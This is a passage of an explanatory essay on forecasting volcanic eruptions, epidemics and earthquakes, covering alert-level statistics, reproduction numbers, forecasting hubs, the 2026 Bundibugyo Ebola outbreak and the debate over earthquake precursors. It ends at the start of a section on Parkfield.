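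Yet the scientists themselves judged that "Pinatubo almost overtook us". They finished a minimum set of data and recommendations only a few days before the unrest began to escalate on June 3. On June 6, six days before the large explosions, they became confident that the volcano would erupt. Officials had planned to test the chain of communication on June 8 but never got the chance. The scientists later wished they had worried less about overstating the danger and more about speeding up the evacuation plans. They also gave some of the credit to luck, since the volcano had followed "a remarkably straight and rapid course toward eruption".

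People needed much of that time. Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, in *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, surveyed 234 survivors from the danger zones. Of these, 86% had received an evacuation order, but three in ten of those people got it at least two days late. Only 58% of those surveyed left when and as the authorities advised. Some of the others had crops to harvest, lacked transport, or thought the eruption wouldn't reach them. All but five eventually left, though the survey couldn't include anyone who died by staying.

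### Nevado del Ruiz, where the warning failed

In November 1985, a much smaller eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia set off mudflows that killed more than 20,000 people, most of them in the town of Armero. Scientists had identified the danger beforehand. Punongbayan and colleagues call the scientists' work "perfectly good" and say that key officials were slow to order precautions because they misunderstood or disbelieved it.

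Better measurements don't seem to explain why Pinatubo went so differently. For most of May, the scientists there did not know whether or when the volcano would erupt. But they were determined to avoid another Ruiz, and they spent much of their time persuading people of the danger. Few residents knew that they lived near a volcano, and terms such as "pyroclastic flow" meant nothing to them. The team therefore made about 50 copies of a video that the volcanologist Maurice Krafft had produced in response to the Ruiz disaster, with footage of hot avalanches, mudflows and falling ash. They showed it to audiences ranging from villagers to the president. People usually reacted with shock or disbelief, but the video gradually convinced some sceptics.

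### How often observatories raise the alert in time

Pinatubo became restless again in July 1992. Lava began to form a dome in the crater, the earthquakes resembled those of June 1991, and sulfur dioxide was declining, as it had just before the 1991 explosions. PHIVOLCS raised the alert to level 5 because an eruption was technically in progress. The dome grew for a few months, with only minor explosions. Local people could see nothing happening, and the scientists thought the long alert had probably lost them some of the trust they had earned. That December they reserved level 5 for large explosive eruptions and replaced "24 hours" with "hours to days".

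A single volcano can't show how well alert levels work in general. A larger record covers 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013, all at places that already had an alert system. The table shows how observatories set the alert level before and during each eruption.

| What the observatory did | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never raised the alert (missed) | 75 | 39% |
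| Raised it only after the eruption began (too late) | 76 | 39% |
| Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption (premature) | 5 | 3% |
| Raised it beforehand, but not to a high enough level (almost) | 28 | 14% |
| Raised it in steps to a suitably high level beforehand (timely) | 10 | 5% |

The hit rate is 19.6%, usually rounded down to 19%, if both "almost" and "timely" alerts count as successes. Only about one eruption in twenty had a fully timely alert.

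The same record gives a higher figure, 55%, for the share of alerts that were appropriate (97 of about 178). This figure counts as correct the 33% of alerts, about 59, that were not followed by an eruption. Volcanologists who reviewed the reports judged that these alerts had matched the volcano's condition, usually because magma had moved and then stopped. The 55% leaves out the 75 eruptions for which nobody raised an alert. Including them as failures lowers the figure to 38%.

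An alert with no eruption after it may describe the volcano accurately, but it is still a false alarm to a family that has left its farm. About 60% of the 97 appropriate alerts had no eruption after them. In Quanta Magazine's *Will We Ever Be Able To Forecast Volcanic Eruptions Like Weather?*, the geophysicist Jessica Johnson similarly estimates that only half of the unrest that looks as if it will lead to an eruption does so. A false alarm rate can't be calculated from the record, because nobody knows how often a volcano became restless and then quiet again without any change in the alert.

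Observatories did better with larger eruptions. About 30% of eruptions rated 3 or above on the explosivity index, which runs from 0 to 8, had an appropriate alert. Small eruptions can be little more than a puff of ash or a burst of steam, with few detectable precursors.

The type of vent also mattered. An open vent lets gas out continuously and allows magma to reach the surface without breaking much rock, while magma at a closed vent has to force its way through. Observatories raised the alert appropriately before 29% of eruptions at closed vents and 15% at open ones. Closed vents also had a larger share of alerts without an eruption (42% against 28%), probably because magma often stalls several times before it breaks through.

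Instruments made the largest difference, but only at well-equipped volcanoes. Volcanoes with one or two nearby seismometers had appropriate alerts before 14% of eruptions, hardly better than volcanoes with almost no equipment. With three or four seismometers, GPS and gas measurements, the figure was 43%. Some of this gap may have other causes, since governments tend to put their best equipment and most experienced staff at volcanoes they already worry about. But it fits what happened at Pinatubo, where the earthquakes alone were ambiguous and gas readings confirmed that magma was rising.

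Some of the failures probably occurred because observatories were cautious about raising alerts. There were 151 missed or late alerts and only five premature ones, so most observatories could raise alerts on weaker evidence without issuing many more premature ones, though more alerts would be followed by no eruption. The record improved somewhat after 2003, and from 2005 observatories issued at least as many alerts as there were eruptions. *State of volcanic eruption forecasting* (Marzocchi, Leonard and Anderson, 2025) argues that scientists and officials should agree before a crisis on how probable an eruption must be for them to act.

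### What the signs leave out

Magnús Tumi Guðmundsson and Christopher Bean reviewed the field in *Science* in May 2026. According to the University of Iceland, Guðmundsson's employer, they concluded that scientists are still far from being able to forecast exactly when an eruption will start, how long it will last or how large it will be.

Lead time varies enormously, even within Iceland. The warning signs were fairly clear before Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010, but at Hekla, short-term precursors have sometimes begun less than an hour before the eruption. Steam explosions can happen without detectable warning. They occur when magma heats a pocket of trapped water until the rock above it bursts, and they are especially dangerous to tourists, who often go close to a volcano that seems quiet.

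An eruption's size is hard to forecast even when there are clear signs that it is coming. Scientists forecast the eruptions at Holuhraun in Iceland in 2014 and Kīlauea in Hawaii in 2018, but nobody foresaw that the ground above the magma chamber would then collapse in both cases. Both eruptions were about ten times larger than expected. Marzocchi and colleagues say volcanologists still have no reliable precursor of size. The Pinatubo team got the size right because the volcano's past eruptions had all been large, but that method would fail at a volcano whose eruptions vary widely in size.

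Scientists also can't reliably tell whether moving magma will reach the surface. In 2023 a large sheet of magma pushed into the crust near the Icelandic town of Grindavík within a few hours but did not erupt, though later intrusions of comparable size did. Once magma is on its way up near Grindavík or at Kīlauea, scientists can track it well enough to predict where it will emerge, and when to within an hour or so. This is much like tracking a hurricane that has already formed, but with hours of lead time instead of days. Tom Winder, a volcano seismologist in Iceland, told Quanta that such precise forecasts are "relatively unusual".

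Many volcanoes have no instruments. Ruby seamount, an underwater volcano near Saipan in the western Pacific, erupted between March and July 2026 without anyone noticing. Newsroom America's *Ruby Seamount Was Quietly Erupting Between March and July 2026, Scientists Discover* (2026) reports that an expedition remapped it in July, expecting no change, and found that the crater floor had risen by about 110 metres. PreventionWeb's *Next-generation forecasting tool for volcanic eruptions* reports that researchers hope to use patterns from other volcanoes for those on land that have never erupted while anyone was measuring, such as Mount Taranaki in New Zealand. Machine learning helps by detecting far more earthquakes than people can. But volcanoes differ greatly, and many have little data for a model to learn from.

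### Forecasts made before the eruption

Many claims about precursors come from data that researchers examined after an eruption. At two volcanoes that erupt often, researchers have been able to test forecasts made in advance.

Axial Seamount, about 480 km off the coast of Oregon, is the best-instrumented underwater volcano in the world and endangers nobody. Its floor rises as magma collects below and drops when the volcano erupts, so William Chadwick and others reasoned that it should erupt when the floor regained the height it had lost. Chadwick, Nooner and colleagues (2021) report in *Axial Seamount* that they used this pattern to forecast the 2015 eruption seven months ahead, within a one-year window. They then expected the next eruption between 2022 and 2026. In late 2024 Chadwick narrowed the forecast to before the end of 2025.

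Axial Seamount did not erupt in 2025, even though its floor had risen higher than in 2015. In Science News' *An underwater volcano off Oregon didn’t erupt in 2025 after all*, Chadwick said that no clear threshold of swelling sets off an eruption, and that "we got lucky in 2015". Before the 2015 eruption, the floor was rising by about 70 cm a year, with intense earthquake activity. Recently it has risen by only 15 to 25 cm a year. Chadwick's new analysis also uses earthquakes, and Chadwick now expects an eruption only after the volcano reaches about 500 a day, which recent trends suggested could happen in 2026. On a slide for colleagues, Chadwick (2026) changed the forecast to "before the end of 2026" and admitted to "moving the goal posts again". Oregon State University's *Has Axial Seamount erupted yet?* says "No, not yet." If Axial does not erupt by the end of 2026, the broad window from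 2021 will have failed along with the narrower forecast.

A single correct forecast was weak evidence for the method, because a volcano that erupts often has a fair chance of erupting in any given year. Researchers need a long series of forecasts that nobody can quietly drop or revise. Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025) describe such a series in *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*. Every month they use live data and a model of how rock fails to make a forecast. They keep the forecast sealed but publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which would no longer match if anyone changed a word. They have promised to release every forecast, right or wrong, and plan to do so after the next eruption.

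Piton de la Fournaise, on the French island of Réunion in the Indian Ocean, has provided a much longer test. François Beauducel and colleagues reported the results in *Jerk, a promising tool for early warning of volcanic eruptions* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. When magma breaks into new rock, the ground moves horizontally, but extremely slowly and faintly, with a jerk of a few billionths of a metre per second cubed. A single sensitive seismometer 8 km from the summit can detect this movement once software has removed the effect of the tides, which also deform solid ground.

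The observatory switched on an automatic alarm in April 2014. IPGP's *“Jerk”, a promising new method for early warning of volcanic eruptions* (2025), a summary by the institute that runs the observatory, says that the alarm gave warning of 22 of the 24 eruptions up to 2023 (92%), from a few minutes to 8.5 hours ahead. This is much stronger evidence than a pattern found in old data, because the system ran unsupervised and nobody could adjust it to fit each eruption afterwards.

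Some alarms were not followed by an eruption, but other measurements showed that each of these came from a real intrusion of magma that stopped underground. The alarm therefore seems to detect moving magma very well but not to indicate whether the magma will reach the surface. Scientists faced the same difficulty near Grindavík. IPGP's summary doesn't give the number of these alarms, so the false alarm ratio can't be calculated from it.

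The researchers planned to begin a test at Etna in Italy in 2026. Few volcanoes erupt often enough for a test as thorough as the one at Piton de la Fournaise on Réunion. That volcano has erupted about twice a year since 1979, according to *Reappraisal of gap analysis for effusive crises at Piton de la Fournaise*, so the researchers could collect data on two dozen eruptions in under ten years. Pinatubo erupts once every 500 to 1,000 years, so collecting data on as many eruptions there would take at least 12,000 years.

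## Epidemics: tracking spread and missing the start

Epidemic forecasting has much the same strengths and weaknesses as hurricane forecasting. Once a disease is spreading, forecasters can usually project its spread a few weeks ahead with some skill, though they often get turning points wrong. They are much worse at recognising the start of a new epidemic, and nobody has identified a pandemic virus before it began infecting people.

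### How fast a disease spreads

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Its speed also depends on the generation time, T, the average gap between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Cases multiply by R once per generation, so:

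doubling time = T × ln 2 ÷ ln R

Suppose a disease causes 1,000 new cases a week, with an R of 1.5 and a generation time of one week. Cases double every 12 days and reach about 3,400 a week after three weeks. A forecaster who wrongly put R at 1.3 would predict about 2,200. That is a third too low, but a hospital using the forecast would still know to prepare for twice as many patients. After twelve weeks, the same mistake would produce a forecast of 23,000 cases a week when the actual number was 130,000.

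Short projections are also more reliable because many of the people who will reach hospital in the next two weeks are already infected. Over longer periods, R changes as people become immune, a new variant spreads or a government closes schools. An alarming epidemic forecast may also turn out wrong because it persuades people to avoid each other, whereas a hurricane forecast has no effect on the hurricane.

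### Why the first cases look harmless

R is an average, so a dangerous virus can still die out if the first person to catch it happens to infect nobody. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with a branching process. Each simulated outbreak begins with one person, who infects a random number of others, and each of them does the same. The simulation stops when nobody in a generation infects anyone, or when the outbreak has become very large.

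An outbreak that starts with one person has some chance, q, of dying out. If that person infects n others, the outbreak dies out only if all n of the new chains do, which has probability qⁿ. So q equals the average of qⁿ over the possible values of n. In a simple version where the number of people each case infects varies moderately, q = 1/R for any R above 1. The chance is higher if a few people cause most of the infections, as happened with SARS and COVID-19.

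| R | Chance of dying out, moderate variation | Chance of dying out, a few people cause most infections |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 86% |

The last column assumes that roughly three-quarters of infected people infect nobody. Under that assumption, even a virus capable of causing a pandemic would usually disappear after a few cases. Similarly, Pekar and colleagues estimated in a 2021 paper in *Science* that more than two-thirds of introductions of a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 would have died out without causing a pandemic.

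A doctor who sees a few unexplained cases therefore can't tell from their number whether they will lead to an epidemic. Larger clusters are more informative, but not always by much. With an R of 1.5, the chance that the chains of infection from ten separate cases all die out is less than 2% if the number of people each case infects varies moderately, but about 50% if a few people cause most infections. By the time a cluster is large enough to be clearly dangerous, the epidemic has usually begun.

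### Rift Valley fever, forecast from the sea

Forecasters have warned of one disease, Rift Valley fever, before an outbreak began. Mosquitoes spread this viral disease among African livestock, and people can also catch it. In East Africa it can seem to vanish for years.

*Climate Teleconnections and Recent Patterns of Human and Animal Disease Outbreaks* traces how Rift Valley fever returned in 2006. The western Indian Ocean was unusually warm, the eastern part was unusually cool, and there was an El Niño in the Pacific. The resulting winds brought more than 200 mm of rain a month to the affected parts of East Africa from September to December. The rain flooded dambos, low-lying wetlands where *Aedes* mosquitoes breed, and some of these mosquitoes already carried the virus from earlier outbreaks. Plants grew quickly and sheltered the adult mosquitoes. Large numbers of infected mosquitoes soon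 appeared in northeastern Kenya and southern Somalia, and people began to fall ill.

Anyamba and colleagues used satellite measurements of sea temperature, rainfall and vegetation greenness to map where outbreaks of Rift Valley fever were likely (*Prediction of a Rift Valley fever outbreak*, 2009). Their maps, made before the outbreak, gave two to six weeks' warning as the disease moved from southern Somalia through Kenya to northern Tanzania. Field investigators then confirmed that the virus was active in the areas they had marked. But this was only one outbreak, and the previous large one in the region was in 1997–98, so it would take decades to collect enough data for a reliable false alarm ratio.

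Longer warnings may be possible. *Surveillance of Arthropod Vector-Borne Infectious Diseases Using Remote Sensing Techniques* reports that sea temperature and vegetation together could forecast the disease up to five months ahead. But *Anomalous High Rainfall and Soil Saturation as Combined Risk Indicator*, which studied outbreaks in South Africa, notes that regional climate forecasts perform poorly for specific places. Vegetation is a more local sign, but it turns green two to eight weeks after heavy rain, which uses up much of the lead time. Livestock owners are also reluctant to vaccinate during the long gaps between outbreaks.

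The warm sea and heavy rain are part of the physical process that leads to an outbreak, just as rising magma is part of the process that leads to an eruption. Forecasters also knew which virus to expect and where it survived between outbreaks, which they would not know about a new disease.

### How accurate the forecasting hubs are

Most epidemic forecasts are for diseases that are already spreading. In the United States, research teams send weekly forecasts in a common format to a "hub" run with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The hub combines them into a single "ensemble" forecast, and researchers later score every model.

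*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers 26 teams that forecast flu hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. Forecasts scored worse if they gave wide ranges or if the actual result fell outside the range. The baseline forecast was roughly that admissions would stay at their latest level. Only 6 of 23 models beat it in the first season, but 12 of 18 did in the second. The ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second. That is good, given that nobody could have known in advance which single model would do best. But the ensemble was less accurate at longer lead times and when admissions changed quickly.

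COVID-19 deaths were easier to forecast than cases. People who die of the disease usually test positive some time earlier, so forecasters could see cases rise before deaths did. They had no equally good early sign for cases. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that an ensemble clearly beat a simple baseline for deaths, but did no better than the baseline for cases three and four weeks ahead. The organisers of the US hub suspended their longer-range case forecasts for a time after finding similar problems.

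The worst forecasting errors came at turning points. An epidemic peaks when R falls below 1, but the drop shows up in case counts only after a delay, so a model that extends the recent trend will overshoot. In the United Kingdom, cases peaked on July 17, 2021. According to *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, every method tested, including human forecasters and an ensemble of models, predicted far too many cases for the three weeks after that peak. Ranges that should have contained the true figure 90% of the time did so at most 69% of the time.

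Australian forecasters made similar errors but were more realistic about their uncertainty. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that their ensemble tended to predict peaks that were too high and to underestimate the start of each wave. In the paper's 2022 examples, however, the real peaks fell within the ensemble's ranges, so a hospital manager could plan more safely with the Australian forecasts even though the central estimates were wrong.

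### Sewage and search engines

Case counts arrive late and miss people who never get tested, so researchers have looked for faster indicators, such as virus levels in wastewater. Infected people shed virus into the sewers whether or not they see a doctor, and laboratories can measure its genetic material.

How much warning wastewater gives depends heavily on what it is compared with. Peccia and colleagues measured the virus in sewage sludge in New Haven, Connecticut, during the first COVID-19 wave in 2020. The sludge signal led positive tests by six to eight days when tests were counted by the date officials reported them, but by only zero to two days when they were counted by the date people took them. It led hospital admissions by one to four days. Most of the apparent week of warning therefore came from slow reporting and would have disappeared with a faster testing system.

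Wastewater testing is more useful when almost nobody has symptoms, but laboratories mostly find only the pathogens they test for. In 2022, laboratories found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered children booster vaccines although no one in the city had been paralysed. In New York State that year, the first sign of the virus was a paralysed man. Stored sewage samples from weeks before he fell ill were later found to contain the virus, but nobody had tested them for polio at the time.

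Google Flu Trends relied on a less direct indicator. Google compared 50 million common search terms with CDC records of doctor visits for flu-like illness and chose the 45 whose popularity matched best. From 2008 it published estimates within about a day, while the official figures took one or two weeks. It then badly underestimated the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which began in spring, and Google revised the method. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) reported that the revised version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point more than double the CDC's figure.

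Lazer and colleagues suggested that Google was partly responsible because it kept changing how its search engine recommended searches to users. Heavy news coverage can also make healthy people search for flu symptoms. The search terms had tracked flu only while people's search habits stayed the same. A simple projection from the CDC's older figures was more accurate, and combining it with the search data was better still. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. They might have lasted longer if Google had regularly corrected them against reports from doctors, as hurricane forecasters correct their models after each season.

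### Two pandemics that nobody saw coming

Before 2009, pandemic planners worried mainly about H5N1, a bird flu circulating in Asia. The next pandemic came instead from a pig virus in North America. The CDC identified the virus in April 2009 in two children in southern California, one of whom had been tested only because a clinic was trying out an experimental device. Smith and colleagues concluded from the virus's genes that it had passed to people several months before anyone recognised the outbreak. Its ancestors had probably circulated for years in pigs that nobody had sampled.

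People noticed COVID-19 sooner. Pekar and colleagues estimated that the first case in Hubei, the Chinese province that includes Wuhan, occurred between mid-October and mid-November 2019. On December 30 an urgent notice from Wuhan's health authority about unexplained pneumonia leaked online, and ProMED, a disease-reporting service, circulated the news that day. The next day the authority publicly reported 27 cases. Automated systems that scan news reports picked up the story at about the same time, but they depended on local doctors noticing something odd first.

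It then took three weeks to establish how serious the danger was. Chinese researchers published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, but officials did not publicly confirm that it spread between people until January 20. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on January 30. Infections doubled about every week, according to estimates from the first Wuhan patients, so they probably grew about sevenfold between the first public report and January 20. On December 31, with much the same information as everyone else, Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan.

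### Ebola in 2026

The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows that health authorities can still miss the start of an epidemic. Its cause is Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the usual Ebola virus. On May 5, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri province that had killed four health workers in four days (WHO 2026). The provincial laboratory tested 20 samples for Ebola, and all were negative. The national laboratory identified Bundibugyo virus on May 15, when there were already 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths. Mooring and colleagues estimate that the virus most likely passed from an animal to a person around February 19, so it probably spread for about twelve weeks before anyone identified it.

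The first tests failed because the standard kit doesn't detect Bundibugyo virus, according to *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026). Their surveillance programme had reported four other worrying events in the region in March and April. One was a cluster of 35 cases in Burundi, five of them fatal, in which tests for more than 200 pathogens came back negative. No one has publicly explained any of the four.

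These events may have had nothing to do with the outbreak. Bhadelia and colleagues point out that undiagnosed clusters are common in the region, and that this one was unusual only because it kept growing. Declaring an emergency for each cluster would have produced mostly false alarms. But sending a sample for broader genetic testing costs very little compared with a large outbreak, so by the cost-loss rule it would be worth doing even if nearly every cluster proved harmless.

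Uganda did much better with the same virus. Its laboratory confirmed an imported case on May 15, four days after doctors took the sample. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) reports that Uganda had 20 cases in total and that its outbreak officially ended on August 27. Uganda also had fewer infections to trace and no war in the affected area, so its faster test doesn't fully explain the better outcome.

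Even after forecasters knew about the outbreak in Congo, they didn't know how large it was. Metaculus' *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026) shows a crowd forecast of 187 deaths in Ituri by May 31, but the reported total was 301. ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), from the European Union's disease agency, cites a model estimate that true infections on June 13 were 3 to 10 times the confirmed count. The same model put R, the average number of people each case infects, between 1.3 and 3.1. If a generation takes two weeks, cases would multiply about fivefold in twelve weeks at an R of 1.3 and more than 800-fold at 3.1.

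The confirmed counts show how quickly growth slowed. The last row uses the total for December 2 from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Doubling time of the total |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 to June 17 | 363 to 896 | about 12 days |
| June 17 to August 22 | 896 to 5,514 | about 25 days |
| August 22 to December 2 | 5,514 to 12,550 | about 86 days |

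Extending the early June trend gives a forecast of about 1,960 cases for June 30, when the official count was 1,406. For August 22 it gives nearly 48,000, almost nine times the actual count. Some of the early growth probably came from laboratories catching up on untested patients.

The CDC's projections of June 5 were more careful. Mooring and colleagues projected the number of cases by August 22 if health workers isolated different shares of the sick. With 20% isolated, there was an 85% chance of at least 10,000 cases and a 65% chance of at least 20,000. With 70% isolated, the chance of at least 10,000 fell to about 6%. A CDC official told ABC News (*Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months*, 2026) that the share isolated appeared to be towards the lower end of this range.

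About 5,500 cases had been confirmed by August 22, but the CDC's model counted all cases, including those nobody confirms, so comparing the two numbers can exaggerate the CDC's error. *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that month that the outbreak might be three times as large as the official figures, or about 16,500 cases, which is well within the CDC's range for 20% isolation. Isolation may also have improved over the summer. ECDC had warned in June that the projections might be too high, because they used an R of about 2.5 when a previous outbreak of the virus had an R of about 1.4, and because they left out people's own precautions. The projections probably were somewhat high, but nobody can score them properly without knowing the true number of infections and how many patients were isolated.

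### Looking for the next virus or the next patient

Because finding outbreaks early is so hard, some researchers have proposed finding dangerous viruses while they are still in animals. In 2018 supporters of the Global Virome Project estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.7 million undiscovered viruses, of which 600,000 to 800,000 might be able to infect people. They wanted to spend $1.2 billion over ten years to catalogue most of them.

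Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen objected that year in the *Nature* article *Pandemics: spend on surveillance, not prediction* that a catalogue would not show which viruses will cause outbreaks, because very few ever do and scientists have too few past cases to learn from. Viruses also keep evolving, so a catalogue would go out of date. They preferred to watch for infections in people who live or work close to animals, and to quickly sequence any virus found.

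Low base rates make it hard to pick out the virus that will cause the next pandemic. Suppose it is one of 700,000 candidates, and a very good model ranks it in the top 1%. Researchers would still have 7,000 viruses to investigate, and developing vaccines against them all would be impractical. A catalogue of wildlife viruses would also miss any pathogen that someone made deliberately, perhaps with help from an AI model.

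*Relevance of national, regional and global virome projects on pandemics prediction* replies that COVID-19 has made the 2018 slogan outdated. It cites a US government research programme on pandemic prediction that opened in 2021, and the project's small cost compared with the losses from a pandemic. The programme shows that funders have become interested, but not that prediction works. The cost argument is stronger, but only if the catalogue would make a pandemic less likely or less harmful.

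Others who model these risks make more modest claims. *The future of zoonotic risk prediction* has a section headed "Prediction is not prevention" and warns against overselling the technology. It notes that the public takes "prediction" to mean anticipating future events, while computational biologists often mean working out what is biologically possible. A map of risky viruses is a prediction in the second sense, and it resembles a long-run earthquake probability. Such a map may help decide where to put laboratories. A model might one day estimate the danger of a newly found virus as soon as its genome is available.

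Virus hunting has also had some practical benefits. PREDICT, a US programme that searched for new viruses in several countries for a decade, ended a few weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic began. *Evolution of pathogen tolerance and emerging infections* credits such programmes with helping scientists to isolate and classify the new coronavirus quickly.

The critics' alternative, testing people who work with animals, seems the better use of limited money. *Mitigating Future Respiratory Virus Pandemics* argues for it because an animal virus found in a worker's airway is already known to pose some risk to humans. This rules out most of the 700,000 candidates. Such testing would still depend on laboratories having suitable tests and following up unexplained results. Scientists had known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007, but in May 2026 the first laboratory to receive samples from Ituri used a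 test that could not detect it.

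## Earthquakes: no reliable precursor so far

Seismologists have sensitive instruments and more than a century of records, but nobody has found a measurement that reliably changes before a large earthquake. Many people claim to have predicted one. sisma's *Why Earthquakes Resist Prediction, and What Seismology Offers Instead* (2026) reports the USGS view that these people count any loose match as a success. Seismologists still disagree about whether a usable precursor could exist.

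### How a fault breaks

The plates of the Earth's crust move past each other by a few centimetres a year. Friction stops them from sliding smoothly along the faults between them, so the rock on either side bends and stores energy like a spring. Eventually the stress on some patch of a fault overcomes the friction, and the patch slips. This adds stress to the neighbouring patches. If they were already close to slipping, the rupture spreads, usually at 2 to 3 km per second.

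The slow build-up of stress is the easier part to study. BBC Science Focus' *Chance of mega earthquake hitting California now at a 'historic high'* describes simulations in which two southern California fault systems, the San Andreas and the San Jacinto, carry more stress than at any time in the past thousand years. But nobody knows how much stress these faults can bear, so the finding can't be used to predict when they will rupture. Chadwick had a similar problem at Axial Seamount, which didn't erupt when its floor rose past its earlier height.

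An earthquake's magnitude depends mainly on how large an area of fault slips, and how far. To estimate the length of the rupture, L, in kilometres from the magnitude, M, the Japan Meteorological Agency's *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報について* (2026) uses a rule of thumb:

log₁₀ L = 0.5M − 1.85

A magnitude 5 earthquake breaks about 4.5 km of fault, a magnitude 7 about 45 km and a magnitude 9 about 450 km. If the rupture runs from one end to the other at 3 km per second, it lasts roughly 1.5 seconds, 15 seconds and two and a half minutes respectively. A magnitude 9 earthquake is still growing long after a magnitude 5 would have stopped.

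### How rare large earthquakes are

The Gutenberg-Richter law describes how the number of earthquakes falls as their size increases:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or above, a reflects how active the region is, and b sets how quickly N falls as M rises. In most places b is close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. If a region has 100 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or above, the logarithm of N is 2, so with b = 1, a must be 6.

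| Magnitude at least | Expected number per year | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 4 days |
| 5 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| 6 | 1 | 1 year |
| 7 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| 8 | 0.01 | 100 years |

Seismologists can therefore estimate the base rate of large earthquakes from a few years of small ones, but this extrapolation is sensitive to b. With the same 100 small earthquakes a year, the average gap between magnitude 8 earthquakes would be 40 years if b were 0.9 and 250 years if it were 1.1.

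Small earthquakes do little to prevent large ones. Energy release increases about 32 times with each step up in magnitude, so it would take around 1,000 magnitude 5 earthquakes to release as much as one magnitude 7. The region in the example has only about 100 magnitude 5 earthquakes for each magnitude 7.

### When an earthquake's size is settled

Some seismologists think that a large earthquake is a small one that kept growing. On this view, all ruptures begin in much the same way, and how far one spreads depends on the stress and strength of the rock farther along the fault. If they are right, an earthquake's final size isn't fixed when it starts, and no measurement near the starting point can reveal it. For example, if an earthquake that reaches magnitude 4 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of growing to magnitude 7, whatever came before it would look the same whether or not it grew.

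The Gutenberg-Richter law fits this view well. If one in ten ruptures that reach magnitude 4 go on to reach magnitude 5, one in ten of those reach magnitude 6, and so on, the result is the law with b = 1. But other processes could produce the same pattern. Satoshi Ide provided more direct evidence in *Nature* in 2019, reporting that some large earthquakes off northern Japan began with seismic waves almost identical to those of much smaller earthquakes nearby.

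Other seismologists think that slow slip leads to large ruptures. A patch of fault creeps, slowly at first and then faster, until the fault breaks. Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, note that laboratory experiments and computer models consistently show this acceleration. *Precursory moment release scales with earthquake magnitude* (2019) argues that larger earthquakes follow more of this early movement. If that holds for real faults, a good enough instrument could warn of an earthquake's size as well as its timing.

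The main difficulty is that the acceleration in experiments and models lasts about a microsecond. Bletery and Nocquet say it could last much longer on real faults, which are far less uniform. Researchers have reported slow slip before some large earthquakes, including the magnitude 8.1 earthquake in Chile in 2014, but not before all of them. They also often see similar slip with no earthquake afterwards.

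Both views could be partly right. Slow slip might start a rupture without determining how far it will spread. In that case, a precursor would show that an earthquake was coming but not how large it would be.

The best-known case against prediction is *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*, which Robert Geller, David Jackson, Yan Kagan and Francesco Mulargia published in *Science* in 1997. They argued that any small earthquake might grow into a large one, depending on fine details of the rock throughout a large volume, which nobody could measure. They also pointed to the long record of failed searches for a precursor, which is good evidence against an obvious precursor but can't rule out one too faint for the instruments of the time. The argument from fine details would rule out nearly all precursors of an earthquake's eventual size, but it assumes that slow slip doesn't control how large a rupture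 becomes, which is the point in dispute.

### Haicheng and Tangshan

On February 4, 1975, after an intense swarm of small earthquakes, officials in parts of Liaoning province in northeastern China got people out of their homes. That evening a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck the city of Haicheng. It killed about 2,000 people, including those who died afterwards from fire and cold. By some estimates, the evacuation prevented up to 150,000 deaths.

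The evacuation saved lives, but it was less of a scientific success than it first appeared. Kelin Wang and colleagues examined the Chinese records for a 2006 paper in the *Bulletin of the Seismological Society of America* and found that no one had issued an official short-term prediction. Local officials made many of the decisions, and some places evacuated while others did not. The style of local houses and the time of day also kept the death toll down.

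Eighteen months later, on July 28, 1976, an earthquake of about magnitude 7.6 destroyed the Chinese city of Tangshan, killing more than 240,000 people by the official count. No comparable swarm came before it, and nobody ordered the city to evacuate.

Foreshocks, the smaller earthquakes that come before a larger one nearby, are the most useful precursor seismologists have. Seismologists have detected them before about 40% of moderate to large earthquakes and about 70% of those above magnitude 7. But any given earthquake has only a 5% chance of leading to a larger one, so an official who ordered an evacuation after every earthquake would be wrong about 19 times in 20. Nobody has found a reliable way to tell a foreshock from an ordinary small earthquake before the larger one arrives. Officials probably acted on the swarm at Haicheng because it was unusually conspicuous.

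### Waiting for an earthquake at Parkfield

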